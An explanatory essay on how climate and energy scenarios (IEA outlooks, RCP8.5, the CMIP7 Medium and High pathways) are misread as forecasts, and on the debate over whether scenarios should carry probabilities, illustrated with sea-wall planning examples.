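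Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) reports that Fatih Birol, who runs the agency, said none of its scenarios were forecasts. The same article puts warming at 2.5 to 2.9°C in the scenarios based on stated or current policies. Evans writes that the outlook finds the world "still on course for" at least 2.4°C. Most readers would take "on course for" as a forecast, although the number depends on governments carrying out certain policies and adding no others.

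### Reading the energy scenarios

People on opposite sides of the political dispute have mistaken different scenarios for what will happen by default. NCEA's *the return of realism in global oil forecasts*, from an American energy think tank, criticized the agency for lacking a forecast of a world that continued along the path "actually unfolding", and welcomed the Current Policies Scenario as filling that gap. But that scenario assumes governments add no policies to those in force, and most governments have added them. Carbon Brief's headline was "Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030 – unless 'stated policies' are abandoned". This treats the Stated Policies Scenario as the default, although some governments may fail to carry out their plans without ever deciding to abandon them.

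The Oman Observer's headline combined the two scenarios, one in which oil and gas demand grows until 2050 and one in which it peaks around 2030. A reader who doesn't know that there are two will see a contradiction and conclude that the agency or the newspaper made a mistake. The article also reports that the agency "predicted" demand of 113 million barrels a day, though it does name the scenario.

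A year later, the one-line description of Blum's *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* (2026), in Fortune, was that oil demand "is projected to peak by 2030", with no scenario named. The Jerusalem Post's headline figure of 4% is also measured from the Stated Policies Scenario in 2035, not from today's level. Confusing the two would do little harm here, because the baseline falls only 3%, from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 97 million.

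These examples show that the misreading continues, but not how common it is. Argus Media and Axios named the scenarios and explained their assumptions. Publishing two baselines side by side probably helps careful reporters, because they have to explain why the numbers differ. It also makes it easier for everyone else to pick the baseline they prefer. Kate Dourian, writing for the Arab Gulf States Institute, observed that the scenario with rising oil and gas demand drew the most comment in 2025.

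### RCP8.5 in American politics

People still argue about old baselines after they are retired. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5. The order described RCP8.5 as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, including more coal use than recoverable reserves could supply, and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely.

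That warning is accurate, and close to what Hausfather and Peters had written in *Nature* five years earlier. But the order cited the use of a worst case as bad science in itself, and an agency can use one to test a dam or a power grid without presenting it as likely. An official who applied a test like the order's coal test to all fossil fuels would also reject High, one of the new scenarios, because it uses more fossil fuel than today's reserves contain.

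In a May 2026 post about the UN's climate committee, Trump was right that researchers now consider emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 implausible, but he credited the decision to the wrong body and treated the scenario as a failed prediction. Carbon Brief replied in a factcheck that the scenario had never been a likely outcome.

The reply is correct, but hundreds of papers had already called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Someone who had read a few of them could reasonably believe that scientists had predicted such a future and were now withdrawing the prediction.

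In August 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) proposed amending the Fifth National Climate Assessment, the US government's 2023 report on climate change. When an assessment relies on very high emissions scenarios, how much officials should change depends on how each passage uses them. An estimate of the money that climate policy would save may need recalculating from a lower baseline. A description of what 4°C of warming would do to maize can stay, as long as it is clear that it describes 4°C and not a particular year. Deleting both kinds of passage would remove sound results.

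### Results for 2150

CMIP7 also extends the period that climate models cover, from 2100 to 2150. The extension makes sense because, as Hausfather points out, people born in the coming decades may live to see 2150. In his calculations, warming under the Medium scenario passes 2°C around 2050 and 3°C around 2110, and has a 25% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Under the High scenario, the chance of exceeding 4°C by then is about 60%, and the chance of reaching 5°C is about 20%.

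In September 2026 Hausfather and Pielke argued over whether such results are "forecasts". By the usual definitions they are projections, because they depend on a particular path of emissions. The one-in-four figure covers uncertainty about how the climate would respond if emissions followed Medium, but not about whether they will. Someone who thought emissions like Medium's had a 20% chance would get only five percentage points of risk from that scenario (0.2 × 0.25), and would have to add the risk from all the others.

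Medium freezes climate policy only until 2100, so its results for 2150 also depend on assumptions that the scenario's name doesn't indicate. Van Vuuren and colleagues considered integrated assessment models of limited use beyond 2100, because nobody knows enough about the societies the models would have to describe, so they extended each pathway with simple rules. Those rules take Medium's emissions from 34 billion tonnes in 2100 to net zero by 2250. If the decline were linear, emissions would be about 23 billion tonnes in 2150. High's emissions stay slightly above their 2100 level until 2180.

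So the one in four chance of 4°C by 2150 assumes that current policies continue only until 2100, followed by cuts that nobody has proposed. The designers chose those cuts so that temperatures would eventually level off and researchers could study ice sheets and sea level in a stable, hot climate. That is a reasonable experimental design, but it provides no evidence about what governments will do in the 22nd century.

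Hausfather warns readers not to treat Medium as a forecast, since policies may change. He also writes that the new set has no business-as-usual scenario and that its narrower range reflects greater clarity about "where the world is heading". A reader could easily take that last phrase to mean that the set is a forecast with a margin of error. Van Vuuren and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that the future could fall outside the range.

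### Policies rarely stay frozen

Taken literally, Medium's condition will almost certainly not be met. Suppose that in each decade the world's climate policies have a 60% chance of becoming stronger overall, a 20% chance of becoming weaker and a 20% chance of staying about the same. If the decades are independent, the chance that policies stay about the same for seven decades in a row is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

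Medium's emissions are much more likely than the story behind them, because other histories could produce the same emissions. Some governments could strengthen their policies while others repealed theirs, or clean technology could fall short of expectations while policy grew stricter. Climate modellers mostly need a plausible level of emissions, which Medium can provide even if its story is implausible.

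Hausfather thinks policies will probably keep getting stronger, as they have over the past two decades, though they could also weaken, as they have in the United States under Trump. If he is right, the Medium scenario is more likely to overestimate emissions than underestimate them. But slower technical progress or faster economic growth could push emissions above Medium without any change in policy.

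Medium can still serve as a benchmark despite these problems. A legislator deciding on a new climate law needs to know what would happen without it. Medium is clearly better than RCP8.5 for that decision, because a legislature can keep its present laws but cannot choose a world that never had any climate policy. Present laws are unlikely to stay unchanged, but assuming they do causes little harm as long as the comparison changes only the law in question.

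A sea wall has to withstand the sea levels that actually occur, which will depend partly on laws that nobody has written yet. The Medium scenario is a useful starting point for an engineer deciding how high to build the wall, but planning for its central estimate alone would treat its assumption of unchanged policy as a prediction and ignore the chance that the climate responds more strongly than expected.

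The label "current policies" will also soon be out of date. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect researchers and governments to assess and use the scenarios between 2028 and 2030, when the policies in Medium will be three to five years old. The IEA avoids most of this delay by publishing a new outlook every year, but CMIP cannot because the climate models take too long to run. By 2030, Medium will leave out several years of new laws and may still include some that governments have repealed.

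## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

An engineer who uses the Medium scenario to plan a sea wall will want to know how likely emissions are to be higher. The scenario's designers give no probabilities, and the IPCC gave none for its scenarios in 2000. Climate researchers have argued since then about whether experts should provide them.

### The argument after 2000

The IPCC's 2000 report also warned readers not to estimate probabilities by counting published scenarios, since many studies might have followed IS92a. Yet the IPCC had left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, which is hard to do without some judgement of how likely they were.

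Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that people who use scenarios can't avoid judging how likely they are. A city that builds a wall for one metre of sea-level rise has treated a larger rise as too unlikely to pay for, whether or not anyone wrote down a number. As IPCC (2007) summarised the argument, if experts decline to give probabilities, decision-makers will supply their own, without the techniques experts have for controlling known biases. According to Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Schneider later argued that telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless unless they also hear how likely that is.

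Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. In their view, scientists can give odds for a physical quantity but not for the choices a society will make. To estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, for example, researchers can compare model runs with temperature records that go back to the 1850s, but they have no such record of how people will choose to live in 2080.

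*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes climate policy as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. Population, income and technology also affect one another, and the links between them may change. If experts publish agreed probabilities anyway, officials may mistake them for facts about the world and prepare for too narrow a range of futures.

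### What evidence can settle

Part of this dispute is about what a probability is. The IPCC's *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities*, a passage from its 2001 assessment, defines the probability of an event as the degree of belief among the report's authors and reviewers, given the evidence. On that definition it makes sense to give odds for emissions in 2100, even though the century will happen only once. People who think probabilities must come from repeated trials will disagree, and no experiment can show which view is right.

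There is some evidence for Schneider's claim that users will supply their own odds, and do it badly. Ho and colleagues note that the climate scientists Wigley and Raper treated a set of baselines without probabilities as equally likely. They also cite a 2017 study of delegates at the Paris climate summit, whose probabilities badly broke the rule that the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%.

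Experts might not do much better at estimating probabilities, so Ho and colleagues gave them an easier task. At three meetings in 2016 and 2017, they showed scenario developers and users pairs of ranges for emissions in 2100 and asked which range was more likely and by how much. They used these comparisons to estimate a probability distribution for each of 66 people. For a baseline with climate policies that were "mild, at best", the typical midpoint was between 54 and 71 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, depending on the meeting. Only three people had a midpoint within the range for SSP5, the storyline behind SSP5-8.5, and nobody had one above it.

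So the people who worked with these scenarios did not think them equally likely, although they published them without odds. They also disagreed widely, and some refused to take part because they objected to putting probabilities on scenarios. The answers from those who did take part already look high beside the Medium scenario, which ends the century at 34 billion tonnes. That comparison is rough, since nobody knows what emissions will be in 2100 and "mild" policy in 2016 differed from the policies of 2025. Still, it gives Grubler and Nakicenovic's side a reason for caution about expert odds.

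### Odds from past trends

Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington, and his colleagues have worked on a method that needs no scenarios. They use the Kaya identity with its last two factors combined into carbon intensity, or emissions per dollar of income. For population, they use the statistical models behind the UN's projections. For income per person and carbon intensity, they fit a model to countries' records since 1960 and use it to generate a range of possible futures. They then convert total emissions into warming, which rises roughly in proportion to those emissions.

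In *Country-based rate of emissions reductions should increase by 80%*, Liu and Raftery (2021) used data up to 2015 and estimated a 5% chance of keeping warming below 2°C if current trends continued. The chance rose to 26% if every country met its first pledge under the Paris Agreement and kept cutting emissions at the same rate after 2030. In *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*, Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025) added data up to 2024 and estimated a 17% chance on current trends.

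The estimated chance more than tripled between the two papers mainly because Jiang and colleagues changed how they convert emissions into warming. When they applied the new method to the old data, they got 18%. The extra nine years of data made almost no difference to that figure, though they cut the chance of more than 3°C from 26% to 9%.

The new data also allow a short test of the 2015 projection, which had emissions growing by 5.3% by 2024. They grew by 5.6%. The projection was close because two errors partly cancelled out. According to the University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025), carbon intensity fell by 25% instead of the projected 20%, while the world economy grew faster than expected.

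The results for 2100 are less reassuring. With data up to 2015, the model gave a 90% chance that annual emissions would be between 15 and 71 billion tonnes. With data up to 2024, the range was 7 to 25 billion. It is surprising that nine more years of data could rule out so much of the old range, and Lempert and colleagues would probably see the new one as falsely precise. The Medium scenario's 34 billion tonnes is above the new range, and so is the High scenario, which its designers consider plausible.

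This is probably because "current trends" and "current policies" are different conditions. Carbon intensity fell quickly after 2015, while many governments were adding climate policies. A model that continues that trend therefore includes some of the effect of policies that governments have not yet adopted, whereas the Medium scenario leaves those policies out.

### Other ways to include future policy

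Van Vuuren and colleagues mention two other attempts at probabilistic projections, both published in 2022. Kevin Rennert and colleagues asked a small group of experts for ranges of future emissions, including the effects of any new policies they expected. They used the answers to estimate a social cost of carbon of $185 a tonne. Frances Moore and colleagues built a simple model of politics in which public opinion, policy and the cost of clean technology affect one another. Their 100,000 runs fell into five groups, whose average warming in 2100 ranged from 1.8 to 3.6°C. Past data only partly determined the model's settings, so the share of runs in each group also depends on the modellers' judgement.

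*Rhodium Climate Outlook 2025*, from the American research firm Rhodium Group, uses statistics on what has driven policy in each country to project how that policy will probably change. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate scenarios probabilities maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* works less directly, turning economists' estimates of the social cost of carbon into odds for future policies, with an adjustment because governments have done less than economists recommend.

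All of these methods depend on a judgement about politics. The Rennert survey leaves that judgement to individual experts, while the others build it into an equation, where it is easier for readers to inspect but also easier to overlook.

### Odds if nothing changes, and odds overall

A probability that assumes no new policy can differ a great deal from an overall probability. The figures in this table are invented.

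| Future climate policy | Chance of this policy | Chance of more than 3°C if it happens | Contribution to the overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Unchanged | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Weaker | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Overall | 100% | – | 25% |

The chance of passing 3°C is 40% if policy stays the same, but only 25% overall. Someone more pessimistic about politics might give stronger policy a 40% chance and weaker policy a 50% chance. The overall chance of passing 3°C would then be 43%, but the chance under unchanged policy would still be 40%. Two people can therefore agree completely about the climate and the economy and still give very different overall odds.

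A legislature deciding whether to strengthen policy should compare the rows, while the engineer with the sea wall needs the overall figure.

The probabilities in Jiang and colleagues are all conditional. The chance of staying below 2°C is 17% on current trends and 20% if countries meet their first pledges and then return to those trends. It rises to 53% if they meet their updated, stricter pledges and keep cutting at that pace. If current trends continue, however, the same model gives China an 8% chance of meeting its updated pledge, and the United States, India and Japan about 0%. These figures don't rule out a deliberate change of course, but they show how far governments would have to depart from current trends to meet the condition for the 53%.

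### Is "plausible" enough?

The designers of the CMIP7 scenarios require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that it has a non-negligible chance of occurring. They give no probabilities, because the methods for calculating them depend on judgements that are "not widely shared across the community". They do expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios between them, since both test the limits of what is plausible. They leave any further judgement of likelihood to later research.

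This standard responds to criticism of the extremes in the previous set of scenarios, including SSP5-8.5 and a scenario with very fast emissions cuts. Van Vuuren and colleagues list Anita Engels and colleagues (2024) among the critics. A plausibility test can remove such scenarios without requiring agreement on whether the rest have a 5% or a 15% chance.

But planners often need to know more than that. Suppose a town can add half a metre to its sea wall for £10 million, and the extra height would prevent £500 million of damage if emissions follow the High scenario and none otherwise. If we ignore the delay between paying for the wall and needing it, the extra height is worth buying if High has more than a 2% chance (10 ÷ 500). A "non-negligible" chance could be 1% or 10%, so the town can't decide from that description alone.

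Whether a probability is negligible also depends on the stakes. Most people would consider a 1% chance of flooding negligible for a car park but not for a nuclear power station, so climate modellers can't set one threshold that suits the owners of both.

Investors have a similar complaint. EDHEC Climate Institute (2025) argues that the price of an asset depends on the average of its possible future earnings, which nobody can calculate without probabilities. It adds that scenarios without probabilities don't help policymakers distinguish a remote danger from a pressing one.

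### Planning without agreed odds

The town doesn't need an exact probability once it knows that 2% is the break-even point. If one expert says 5% and another says 15%, the town should build the higher wall either way. Their disagreement matters only if one of them thinks the chance is below 2%.

Lempert and colleagues recommend a more elaborate version of this. Analysts start with a policy and test it in thousands of simulated futures, rather than agreeing on odds first and then choosing a policy. They look for what the futures where the policy fails have in common, and ask whether a cheap change to the policy would help. They consider probabilities last, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify choosing a different policy.

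Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, applied this thinking to Hausfather and Peters's commentary in *Nature*, which had asked for probabilities as well as an end to the "business as usual" label. Lawrence et al. agreed that RCP8.5 is not among the most likely scenarios, but they objected to a single set of best-estimate odds because it could give planners false certainty and lead to expensive corrections later. They prefer plans that can change. For example, the town might build a wall now on foundations wide enough for a taller one, and decide in advance what rate of sea-level rise would trigger the extension.

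This is good advice where the first step is cheap and the later steps stay open. It helps less with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as where to put a new railway. It also still requires judgements of likelihood, because somebody has to choose which futures to test. If the set includes a future that can't happen, the plan may include expensive protection against it. Lempert and colleagues concede that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, and that the usual one is probably more useful where science can define the problem tightly.

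### Unlikely scenarios as stress tests

A scenario can be unlikely and still account for much of the risk. Suppose a wall has a 1 in 10 chance of overflowing in a given year late this century if emissions are very high, and a 1 in 200 chance otherwise. If very high emissions have a 5% chance, the overall risk in that year is:

*0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.01, or about 1 in 100*

Just over half of that risk comes from the scenario with a 5% chance. An engineer who left it out would think the wall was about twice as safe as it is. Ho and colleagues warn coastal planners about this mistake because planners often design for floods expected less than once in a hundred years, and estimates of such floods depend heavily on the highest projections of emissions and sea level.

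A stress-test scenario doesn't have to be likely, because planners use it to check whether a flood wall would hold under very high emissions. But it needs a label saying that it is unlikely and what it is for, such as "Stress test: very high emissions, well above current trends." Without the label, a later reader may mistake the flooded area on the engineer's map for a forecast.

Even a stress test needs a limit, since engineers can always imagine a higher sea level. A rough judgement of likelihood is usually enough to set that limit.

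### Would labels or odds help readers?

There is little direct evidence on whether any of these remedies would change how people read scenarios. Some of the best comes from the expert survey, in which two of the groups also gave odds for a world that carries out the Paris Agreement. In one group seven out of ten people gave a lower midpoint than for the baseline, and in the other 16 out of 18 did. So experts do respond when a question states its policy assumption, but these were tiny groups of specialists who, unlike newspaper readers, had been told to think about the assumption.

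Stating numbers seems to help readers understand phrases about probability as intended. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported a study of how people in 24 countries interpreted sentences from the IPCC. Readers took phrases such as "very unlikely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and they came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included a numerical range. This is a good reason to write "less than 10%" beside "unlikely" on a scenario, provided somebody is willing to defend the 10%.

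The IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods*, also from the 2001 assessment, passes on advice to restate the probability of a single event as a frequency and to define carefully what is being counted. For Jiang and colleagues' result, that might be "9 of every 100 futures simulated from current trends pass 3°C". The phrase is a little clumsy, but it reminds readers that the futures come from a model and are conditional on current trends.

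Publishing several scenarios has had mixed results. Because there was an even number of RCPs, researchers had no middle one to adopt, but many adopted the highest one instead. That was also the only no-policy scenario, so their choice doesn't show that offering several baselines would fail. A fairer test would offer users two or three no-policy baselines from the same model and see which they chose.

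People can also drop the condition when they quote a probability. A headline writer will prefer "a 17% chance of staying below 2°C" to "a 17% chance of staying below 2°C if current trends continue" because it is shorter. Readers would then mistake a conditional probability for an overall one, much as they have mistaken baselines for forecasts.
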